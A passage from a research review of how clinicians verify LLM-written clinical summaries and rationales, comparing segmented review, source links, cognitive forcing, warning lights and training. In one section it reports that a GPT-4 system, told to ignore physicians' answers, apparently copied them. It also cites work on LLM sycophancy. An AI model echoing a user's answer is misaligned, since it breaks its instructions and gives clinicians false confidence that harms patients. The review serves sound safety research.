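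Errors also cluster in particular parts of a document. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) covers 100 emergency visits summarised by GPT-4. Invented content appeared in 42% of the summaries, most often in the plan for the patient's care. Omissions appeared in 47%, mostly from the patient's account of the illness and the physical examination. A reviewer with one minute would therefore do better to check the plan for things that nobody ordered, and the history for missing facts, than to read everything at the same speed. The pattern may well differ for newer models.

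### What clinicians say they verify

Stoiacovici and colleagues asked staff at a large Romanian hospital how thoroughly they check AI output. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT. They said they checked an average of 70% of the outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Sixty-four percent had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

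If errors are equally common in the outputs that these users don't check line by line, about 30% of errors could be found only by chance, even if the line-by-line checks were perfect. The real share is probably higher, because people tend to overstate how conscientious they are. Such impressions can be far from the facts. Nearly a third of the Stanford physicians believed that the AI saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, while the measured average was 2.9 minutes. "Line by line" may also mean rereading the text without opening the patient's record, which would expose a clumsy sentence or an obvious invention but not the wrong reading of "NAD".

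Users who trusted the AI's accuracy more reported checking a smaller share of its output. The correlation was modest (−0.31), and the survey can't show which came first. Complacency would explain it, but poor checking could also have produced the trust, as in the letter-search experiment described earlier. About 73% of regular users were concerned about factual errors, compared with 77% of other staff, so the two groups don't seem to differ much in their general worry about mistakes.

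Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend that hospitals treat verification as a skill that people can learn. Their survey examined whether training was associated with AI use, but not whether trained users checked more carefully or caught more errors.

### Comparing drafts with signed records

To measure how well clinicians catch errors, a hospital has to keep the raw AI draft and compare it with both the signed record and the source notes. Comparing the draft with the signed record shows what the clinician changed. The source notes are needed to tell whether those changes were improvements and whether anything is missing from both versions.

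| Raw draft | Signed record | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | Error gone | The clinician removed it, knowingly or by chance |
| Contains an error | Same error | The error survived |
| Correct | Contains an error | The clinician introduced it |
| Leaves out a fact | Still leaves it out | The omission survived |

Yesil recommends this kind of comparison after the paediatric trial, arguing that hospitals should measure what reviewers miss as well as what they change. An edit log does not record the errors and omissions that survive review, because the clinician did not change them. *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026) reports that some senior doctors worry about omissions by an AI discharge tool on trial at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London.

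Comparing the versions can also reveal errors that a reviewer noticed but did not correct. A blog post by rationals, *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*, describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI summary in his record listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina, with drugs and doses, and named a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". According to the health service, a member of staff had spotted problems in the draft but was distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. A survey would probably count this as a successful check, even though the saved record would have matched the raw draft word for word.

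The comparison takes work because a second reader has to check the source notes closely enough to find errors the first clinician missed, and can miss some too. A hospital can do this for a sample of records, or plant known errors in test drafts, as a later section describes. The results can also lead to fixes that don't depend on reviewers being vigilant. If wrongly expanded abbreviations keep getting through review, the hospital can give the LLM a list of the abbreviations it uses, or have the LLM leave the shorthand as the doctor wrote it.

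## Does reviewing a rationale in segments help?

A physician can miss a wrong expansion of "NAD" because the sentence around it reads well. Segmented review is meant to prevent this by having the physician check a rationale one step or section at a time, with the evidence for each claim in view. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mostly on students and laypeople. In clinical studies, they have measured whether doctors like such tools and work faster with them, but not whether doctors catch more errors.

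### How segmented review works

Software first divides the rationale into separate claims. One sentence may contain a test result, a rule and a conclusion, which the physician would otherwise have to separate herself. The screen then shows one claim at a time, so she doesn't have to keep the rest in mind. The evidence appears beside the claim, such as the line of the ultrasound report that gives the valve area, which saves her from searching the record or remembering a number while she switches screens.

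She then marks the claim as supported, wrong or uncertain, so she doesn't have to remember which claims she doubted. After marking every claim, she judges the whole rationale by checking whether its conclusion follows from the supported ones. This last step adds mental work because she has to recombine claims that the software separated.

The evidence beside each claim has to be the source passage itself. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) notes that a citation alone may leave the reader searching a document for the part that supports the claim. Its stricter standard requires LLMs to quote the source word for word, with a quotation that fully supports the claim on its own. Adding more of the AI's reasoning may be less useful. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), LLMs looked for planted errors in the work of an AI agent that handled patient records. They needed the record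 data to find errors that the final answer hid, and the agent's reasoning helped little. This result may not hold for clinicians.

### Checking mathematics one step at a time

The main experiment on dividing up reasoning comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). In it, 125 students at two American universities checked an LLM's solutions to school-level word problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, judged whether each was correct, and identified the wrong step in any they judged incorrect.

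| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students judged solutions and located errors significantly more accurately with each of the three new formats than with plain text, and the differences among the three were not significant. Students were also a little faster with the new formats, but none of the pairwise differences in time was significant. The paper reports the same overall test result for both accuracy measures and for time, which is probably a copying mistake.

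Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, more than the average in any format. The new formats could therefore have raised scores partly by making students more suspicious. But suspicion alone wouldn't have helped them find the wrong step, so the better results for locating errors are more convincing. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

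The study also can't show that dividing the text caused the improvement. The new formats put the problem beside the solution, summarised the key numbers and gave each variable its own colour. Students did about as well with the code-like format, which didn't hide the later steps, as with text shown one step at a time. The summary and colours may account for much of the improvement.

The solutions had only four to seven steps, and everything the students needed to check them was on the screen. One of the nine error types was a missing step, the nearest equivalent to a clinical omission. The formats made no significant difference for that or any other individual type, but each student saw only one example of each type.

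Lim and colleagues, who did measure false alarms, got a less favourable result for reasoning in parts. Participants located 95.5% of errors in plain step-by-step reasoning and 90.5% in reasoning that broke the problem into smaller problems. They wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions in the plain format and 20.8% in the divided format.

Zhou and colleagues displayed the same reasoning in different ways, whereas Lim and colleagues had the model reason differently for each format. Together, the two experiments suggest that a hospital should split the rationale it already has into segments rather than ask the LLM for a more elaborate one.

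### Marking suspect steps

Some models write chains of thought with over a hundred steps, too many to check one by one. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a system that maps a long chain and marks the steps most likely to be wrong. It splits the text into sentences, sets aside those that make no checkable claim, and works out which earlier sentences each remaining sentence depends on. It then checks factual claims against web searches, and translates inferences into formal logic to test whether they follow from their premises.

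The user sees a diagram with suspect steps in red and lines that trace how an early mistake affects later steps. Clicking on a red step shows the evidence against it or the premises behind it. In one test case, a mathematics student followed the red lines back from a wrong answer through a 97-step calculation and found that the model had borrowed from the thousands column in a subtraction without reducing that digit.

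Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's marking on 13 chains with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it marked 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found fewer of the errors (66%) but gave fewer false alarms, with 43% of its marks correct. Many of ReasonDiag's false alarms came in bursts, because one early misjudgement led it to mark the later steps too.

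Sixteen people then used the system on two problems and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. No comparison group read the plain text, so the ratings don't show that the system helped people find more errors. Some participants had trouble following the diagram when many lines crossed, and one said that working out why a step was wrong still took a fair amount of reasoning.

ReasonDiag left about a fifth of the wrong steps unmarked, and a busy reviewer may assume an unmarked step has been checked. The table shows what would happen if a physician normally caught 60% of wrong steps and the software marked 80% of them.

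| How the physician works | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Checks every step, without marks | 60% |
| Checks only marked steps and catches 60% of the errors there | 48% |
| Checks only marked steps and catches 90% of the errors there | 72% |
| Catches 90% of errors in marked steps and 60% in unmarked ones | 84% |

If she checks only the marked steps, she has to catch more than 75% of the errors there to do as well as she did without the software. She might manage that by concentrating on a few steps, but with two false alarms for every real error, she could also start dismissing the marks. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether people stopped checking unmarked steps. That is a concern because the breast-screening readers described earlier missed many more cancers when the AI failed to prompt them.

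### Detail on request and links to the record

Progressive disclosure means showing a short version first and more detail when the reader asks for it. Springer and Whittaker (2018) proposed it in *Progressive Disclosure* as a way to make intelligent systems understandable. A clinician might first see a diagnosis with three reasons, then open each reason to see the test result behind it.

Muralidhar (2025), in *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, tried this in prototypes for an AI diagnosis tool and interviewed eight doctors and eight medical students. Their feedback supported giving explanations gradually and in small pieces. But these were opinions about a design, and the results might have been different if the clinicians had had to find errors, as in the mathematics experiment.

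Several studies have linked each statement in an AI summary to its source in the patient's record. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026), 46 clinicians and medical students could click any sentence to open the original note at the matching line. They gave the interface an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and liked being able to verify a statement without losing their place. The researchers, one of whom works for a health software company, did not measure whether anyone caught an error.

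In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure, using either the record alone or the record plus an AI summary with references to the source notes. With the summary, they took 9.5 minutes per patient and answered 87% of questions correctly; without it, they took 10.3 minutes and answered 88% correctly. Neither difference was significant. The references were at the bottom of the summary, and physicians asked for a way to see them without scrolling down.

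When they had a summary, the physicians relied on it alone for about 70% of the questions. They did so least often (28%) for questions about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. This may have been good judgement, since such a reason could exist even if the summary didn't mention it. The researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show whether the references would have exposed any.

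The largest improvement in error detection was among patients and other laypeople. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, gave 20 people medical notes with AI summaries and asked questions that they could answer only by noticing where the two disagreed. They got 70% right with links from each phrase to its source, compared with 12.5% without links. By my count from the study design, that would be 28 of 40 answers with links and 5 of 40 without.

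The questions directed readers to the disputed passages, but physicians get no such guidance when they have a summary to approve. Experts also checked 159 of the links and found that only 129 were completely correct.

The material shown beside a claim matters as much as how quickly it appears. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 laypeople to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an LLM's explanation of whether the fact was right. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported averages.

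| Beside each answer | Time per answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | about 74% | about 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | about 81% | about 84% |
| LLM's explanation | 25 seconds | about 40% | about 98% |

The paragraphs saved time without making people miss more errors, though they led people to reject more correct answers. The LLM's explanations saved the most time, but people who read them missed most of the errors. A segmented display that puts more AI prose beside each claim could therefore be worse than an unsegmented one.

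### An anticoagulant recommendation in five segments

In another invented case, a 78-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The LLM recommends rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents clots, at 20 mg a day. Its rationale gives a wrong value for his kidney function and doesn't mention that he takes itraconazole, an antifungal that can raise rivaroxaban levels in the blood and cause bleeding. The software divides the rationale into five segments.

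| Segment | Evidence beside it | Physician's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. He has atrial fibrillation | Heart tracing confirms it | Supported |
| 2. His age, diabetes and high blood pressure justify an anticoagulant | Problem list and guideline | Supported |
| 3. His creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is 68 ml per minute | Latest result is 38 | Wrong |
| 4. The usual dose is 20 mg a day if clearance is above 50 | Prescribing guide, which gives 15 mg for a clearance of 38 | Supported |
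| 5. He should take 20 mg a day | Segments 3 and 4 | Wrong |

Segmenting the rationale exposes the kidney error because it puts 68 and 38 side by side. The physician corrects the value and lowers the dose to 15 mg. She has judged every segment and caught a mistake, so the recommendation may look safer to her than before. But no segment mentions itraconazole, so nothing on the screen prompts her to look for it. Prescribing guidance advises against combining the two drugs, and lowering the dose for his kidneys doesn't solve that problem.

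Even the kidney error is easy to see only if the software shows the right evidence. If the LLM took 68 from a two-year-old blood test, a link to that test would make segment 3 look supported. The interface that Parambath and colleagues tested links each sentence to the most similar sentence in the original note. This is a sensible way to find a source, but it is poorly suited to finding a newer result that contradicts the source. For values that change, the display should also give the date and the latest result.

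To catch the interaction, the physician needs a final check that starts from the decision instead of the rationale. A checklist for an anticoagulant might include kidney and liver function, other medicines, past bleeding, a recent blood count and planned surgery. She looks for the segment that covers each item. No segment covers other medicines, so she opens the current medication list and finds itraconazole.

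Verma and colleagues built a similar list into the AI's task by having experts specify what every heart failure summary should contain. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) grades LLMs on six separate stages of reasoning, including a check for critical errors such as altered values, omitted calculations and untested values treated as real. Both approaches work only for problems that someone has listed in advance.

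Readers can also look for omissions by starting from the record. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' interface, readers could hold down a key to highlight every passage of the source that the summary had used. The unhighlighted text was missing from the summary, though most of it would usually be unimportant. The experiment didn't test whether this helped people find omissions.

### Time, routine clicking and the overall picture

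The students in Zhou and colleagues' study took about a minute to check four to seven steps, or roughly 11 seconds a step. At that rate, checking a rationale with 30 claims would take five and a half minutes, more than half of a typical British general practice consultation. Clinical claims may well take longer. The physicians who validated summaries for Kambhamettu and colleagues needed 10 to 25 minutes to check about 150 words against a 300-word note, although that time included checking the links and proposing corrections.

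A full search for omissions takes even longer. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of just over seven minutes to read and absorb a simulated primary care record. Using a short list like the one for anticoagulants is much quicker, which is the main argument for accepting its gaps.

Clinicians who can choose what to inspect tend to inspect little. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians summarising complex cases opened an average of 2.9 links to source notes per review, though they may have chosen those links well. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians who leave some AI text unchecked may be focusing on the passages they think are likely to contain errors.

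Software could instead require a verdict on every claim, but that encourages routine clicking. A physician who reviews 20 rationales a day with 30 claims each would have to give 600 verdicts. If 2% of the claims are wrong, 588 of those verdicts should be "supported", and she may soon be clicking it before she reads the evidence. The hospital would then have a record of checks that didn't take place. Requiring verdicts only on claims that could change the decision, such as those about kidney function and dose, would reduce the clicking, but someone would have to choose those claims correctly.

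Segmentation can also obscure how the claims fit together. In the aortic stenosis case, a physician could mark the narrowed valve and its link to fainting as supported without asking whether an arrhythmia caused this faint. Irons and colleagues found signs of a similar problem with answers that drew on several parts of an article. People given the full text were the most accurate on these answers, although their lead over people given three paragraphs could have been due to chance. The physician should therefore be able to see the complete rationale and open the complete record when she makes her final judgement.

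### What a trial with clinicians would need to measure

A useful trial would compare four versions of the same rationales: plain text, plain text with source links, segments without links, and segments with links. This would separate the effect of dividing the text from the effect of linking it to the evidence. Either all four groups or none should record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, because doing so could itself change the results.

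Most of the rationales should be correct, as they would be in practice, so that the trial can measure false alarms. The wrong ones should include misquoted facts, false medical claims, bad inferences and omissions, and the trial should report results separately for each type of error. The overall detection rate could rise because clinicians caught more misquoted numbers, even if they missed as many drug interactions as before.

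The researchers would also need to record the final decision, the total time including the check for omissions, and which evidence each clinician opened before giving a verdict. Verdicts given within a second or two, with the evidence unopened, would reveal routine clicking. This habit may take weeks to develop, so a single session would probably miss it. If the software marks suspect steps, the researchers should plant some of the errors in unmarked steps.

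Such a trial would need about 150 reviews of wrong rationales in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%. If each clinician reviewed 40 rationales, four of them wrong, each group would need at least 38 clinicians, and more to allow for differences between individuals. Measuring the effect on each type of error separately would require several times as many.

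## Do an independent first judgement, warnings or training help?

Segmented review starts from the AI's text, so the physician already has "severe aortic stenosis" in mind when she checks the first claim. Staged review requires her to see the evidence and record her own judgement before she sees the AI's output. She might read the ultrasound report and the recent blood tests, type "stenosis, arrhythmia or anaemia", and then open the LLM's page. If the page leaves out the anaemia, she has a good chance of noticing because she has just thought of it herself.

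Recording a judgement first is one form of cognitive forcing. Before they had AI advice, doctors used other forms, such as checklists and deliberate pauses before settling on a diagnosis. Designers of AI tools can also make the clinician wait for the answer, or hide it until she asks for it.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI-assisted decisions. They asked 199 online workers to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In two designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, they saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button,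 depending on the design.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It also didn't improve overall accuracy. We can infer from the figures that when the AI was right, people in the forcing groups picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. This cancelled out the gain from reduced overreliance. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded first judgement to a 30-second wait.

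Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Their ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. But people tended to perform best when the AI was wrong if they were using the systems they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose a design by asking its staff might well choose one that helps them less with the AI's errors.

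Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy mental effort (a trait called need for cognition). When the AI was wrong, fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the half of participants who scored higher on this trait. In the other half they rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. The gap narrows if only the choice of ingredient counts, with rises from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The evidence that forcing helps some people less is therefore weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

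### Whether the AI goes first or second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 85% and 82% scores mentioned earlier, varied whether physicians saw the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 wrote down their diagnoses and next steps, pasted them into the system with the case, and could then revise them. The system also offered both groups a comparison of the two analyses, with a critique of each diagnosis.

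Two physicians marked the answers without knowing which group had written them. The average score was 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 percentage points). The AI alone scored 87%. The baseline of 75% came from the second group's first answers, so part of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

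For the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) than those who answered first. This counts against recording a judgement first, but only when the AI is as good as this one. The AI scored at least as well as either group of physicians, so deferring to it usually helped. In the group that answered first, these scores rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't measure how well either order protects against wrong advice.

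The AI's analysis also depended on what the physician had written. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list of five in 48% of cases when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The researchers had instructed the system to ignore the physician's answers when generating its own analysis, and they conclude that it sometimes failed to do so. They looked for this only after the trial, in a small sample, but the difference is very large.

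A physician who sees the AI agree with her will reasonably become more confident, but that confidence is unjustified if the AI copied her answer. Suppose she is right in 70% of cases and the AI in 85%, their mistakes are unrelated, and when both are wrong they name the same wrong disease one time in five. If they agree, the diagnosis has a 99% chance of being right. If the AI instead repeats her answer in half of all cases, that chance falls to 81%.

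Software can prevent this by running the AI's analysis before the AI receives the physician's answer, and showing the result after the physician has answered. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* also recommends recording the two judgements independently, but as an idea to test.

Everett and colleagues found that physicians who made their own judgement first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds compared with 631), but the difference was not significant. Six physicians in that group hadn't followed the instructions, and without them the difference was 92 seconds. For a physician who consults an LLM 20 times a day, an extra 57 to 92 seconds each time adds up to 19 to 31 minutes a day.

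### When a correct first answer gives way

A recorded judgement protects a patient only if the physician keeps it when she is right and the AI is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these. Of the diagnoses they adopted, 96% were correct.

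Clinicians were much less successful when the AI was wrong. In 13 assessments, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the AI disagreed. By subtraction, they kept a correct answer against the AI in roughly 28 to 33 others, so they gave up about 30% of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted, even though they had committed to an answer first. Another 33 correct diagnoses became wrong although the AI had agreed with them, so people sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to wrong advice.

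Laypeople can be much easier to sway. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice before seeing an AI's suggestion with a written explanation. Those with no experience of AI switched from a correct choice to a wrong suggestion 73% of the time, and from a wrong choice to a correct suggestion 77% of the time, so choosing first hardly helped them tell good advice from bad.

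One explanation is that people compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 1992 study by John Lee and Neville Moray that described this trade-off. In a small analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's contradictory answer by 0.58. For someone with a 50% chance of switching, one more point of confidence would lower that chance to 37%, and two more would lower it to 25%.

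Recording a first judgement doesn't make an unsure physician more confident in it. She may type "moderate stenosis", read a page of fluent reasoning for "severe", and conclude that the LLM has noticed something she missed. Switching can even increase confidence. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, participants switched in 148 of the 324 trials in which the AI contradicted them, and were then slightly more confident than they had been in their original diagnosis. Those who kept their own diagnosis became less confident. A hospital therefore can't assume that clinicians will feel unsure enough after a questionable switch to ask a colleague.

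This may be why judging first didn't help the doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, who seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

### When clinicians hold on too firmly

People can also keep a wrong first judgement after seeing a correct AI suggestion. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's suggestions from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The second group revised 70 of its 10,560 judgements, including only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's suggestions.

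The results differ greatly from the ear study's, but the veterinary AI gave people less reason to change their answers. When it flagged a finding, it was right only about half the time. Changing an answer also meant revisiting one of 33 decisions about the same X-ray, most of them about findings that weren't there.

On findings where experts usually agree, the radiologists who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. If they are real, judging first would improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. Judging first didn't measurably slow the radiologists down, but it made them less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

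In a related arrangement, an AI checks what the clinician has already entered. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested this with real patients in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (clinicians with a three-year diploma) at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a system that raised a red alert during the consultation when it classified something as wrong or harmful.

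An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate in about 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the panel considered most of their decisions about the advice unjustified. They wrote better notes and treatment plans than colleagues without the system, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Treatment failed within 14 days in about 2% of each group, with no significant difference. In this setting, ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than accepting bad advice, and a design that made clinicians more sceptical could have made that problem worse.

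### A traffic light for AI advice

Warnings take less time than an independent judgement because they can direct a physician to the cases that most need one. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who ran the 2025 trial of trained physicians, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

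Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw two warnings. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, averaged from the judgements of three LLMs from different developers and shown as a number and a traffic light. The warned group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the score covers all six cases equally and the whole gain came from the three with errors, the warnings raised scores in those three by about 15 points.

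This is the best evidence that a simple warning helps physicians who use LLMs, but it doesn't show how the warning worked. Physicians may have checked the red cases more carefully, or they may have just rejected whatever was red. Both would raise the score, but only more careful checking involves more clinical judgement. The trial also tested the two warnings together, so either warning could account for the gain.

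According to the trial's registration, as reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light would turn red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident. The planned models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three had also written the advice.

An average can hide a useful disagreement. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85% and the three ratings were 98%, 97% and 65%, the average would be 87% and the light would be orange. The two high ratings would mask the low one from the model that had found the error. Showing the lowest rating as well would reveal the disagreement, but it would also cause more false alarms.

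A rating system can probably also catch a planted error more easily than one the LLM makes itself. The researchers wrote the mistakes into the advice, so GPT-5.1 was judging text that differed from its own work. In practice, the models may all make the same mistake. If the patient's file contains an old letter that wrongly reports severe stenosis, all three models might rely on it, and the physician would then see a reassuring light when she needed a warning.

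Whether warnings still help in that situation depends on how much the clinician relies on the warning light's colour. Suppose 1,000 recommendations contain 50 errors, and without the light she catches 60% of them and misses 20. With the light, she catches 85% of the errors marked red, but she checks the unmarked advice less carefully and catches only 20% of the errors there. If the light marks 80% of the errors, she misses 14. If it marks only half, she misses about 24, which is more than she missed without it. If she checked the unmarked advice as carefully as before, she would miss about 14 even with only half the errors marked.

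To test whether physicians shift their reliance from the advice to the light, researchers would need to show them some wrong recommendations with a green or orange light and some correct ones with a red light. The registration included a plan to compare results by colour, but the 7.6-point difference combines all the colours. The trial also lasted a single session, and physicians who saw the light every day might learn to trust it as they learn to trust an LLM with a good record.

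### Letting the AI express doubt

An LLM can also warn users itself by saying it is unsure. In a review of about 50 papers, Microsoft (2024) reports that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", help reduce overreliance, as do an AI's critiques of its own answer. But in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people shown the AI's suggestion immediately did no better if the design also displayed a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain.

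Expressed uncertainty has the same weakness as the traffic light, because a confident mistake looks safer when other answers come with doubts. Even justified doubts can do harm. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, in which AI assistance did not improve performance on average. It worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made the radiologists' readings worse.

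An AI that gave no advice when unsure would avoid this problem. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found no sign that withholding advice in this way changed people's confidence in their first answers. Rajpurkar also proposes showing clinicians the AI's advice only when they themselves are unsure. That saves time, but a physician who is confident and wrong would get no help.

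Letting people decide when to consult the AI has another drawback. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people who could consult an AI almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer, although its advice was usually wrong. When they earned nothing extra for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but were right only about a third as often. Rewarding accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately.

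### What training can and can't do

Training is the easiest remedy for a hospital to introduce, but it has the weakest evidence. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, trained physicians still did worse with flawed advice. Neither that trial nor the warning trial had an untrained comparison group.

Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which measures at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases in advance. One likely reason is that a physician can know about automation bias and still not recognise it in a given case, since a wrong rationale that convinces her doesn't feel like bias.

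By the earlier rule, checking is worth a physician's time if it takes less than the AI's error rate × her chance of catching an error × the loss from missing one. If a course persuaded her that the LLM is wrong in 5% of cases instead of 1%, the time she considers worth spending would rise from 22 seconds to 1.8 minutes, using the earlier figures. That is an improvement, but it still isn't enough time to read a 1,500-word rationale, and a long run of outputs without a visible error could lower her estimate of the error rate again.

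Practice with known AI errors is more promising than a lecture because it gives clinicians feedback they rarely get in clinic. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, an independent first assessment, and a pause when the advice conflicts with what the clinician sees at the bedside. These are proposals rather than tested results. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot, and notes that there is little research on automation bias at that stage of training.

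To test training properly, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to a course or no course, give both groups the same mix of correct and incorrect advice, and repeat the test months later. Without the correct advice, a course that taught clinicians to reject everything would look successful.

### How the remedies compare

| Measure | What it changes | Time cost | Best evidence | Known failure |
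|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The clinician commits herself before the AI can influence her | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per case for Everett and colleagues' physicians | Laypeople followed fewer wrong suggestions in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, which pooled three designs | She gives up a correct answer or ignores a good correction, and the AI may copy her |
| Delaying the AI's answer | She has time to think | 30 seconds in the one test | The same pooled result | People still followed nearly half of the wrong suggestions |
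| AI only on request | She sees advice only if she wants it | Little, if she seldom asks | The same pooled result | People with access to AI rarely admit they don't know |
| AI check of her entries | She gets an alert about a possible mistake | No clear increase in Kenya | Better notes and plans, with no significant change in treatment failure, in Agweyu and colleagues' trial | Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of red alerts |
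| Benchmark figure and traffic light | She sees which advice to doubt | Seconds to read, plus any extra checking | A 7.6-point gain among 72 physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial | A wrong rating can make wrong advice look safe |
| Expressed uncertainty | She sees when the AI has doubts | Seconds to read | Microsoft's review reports less overreliance | Uncertain advice made radiologists less accurate |
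| Training | She knows more about AI errors | 10 to 20 hours in advance | No comparison here with untrained clinicians | Trained physicians still did worse with wrong advice |
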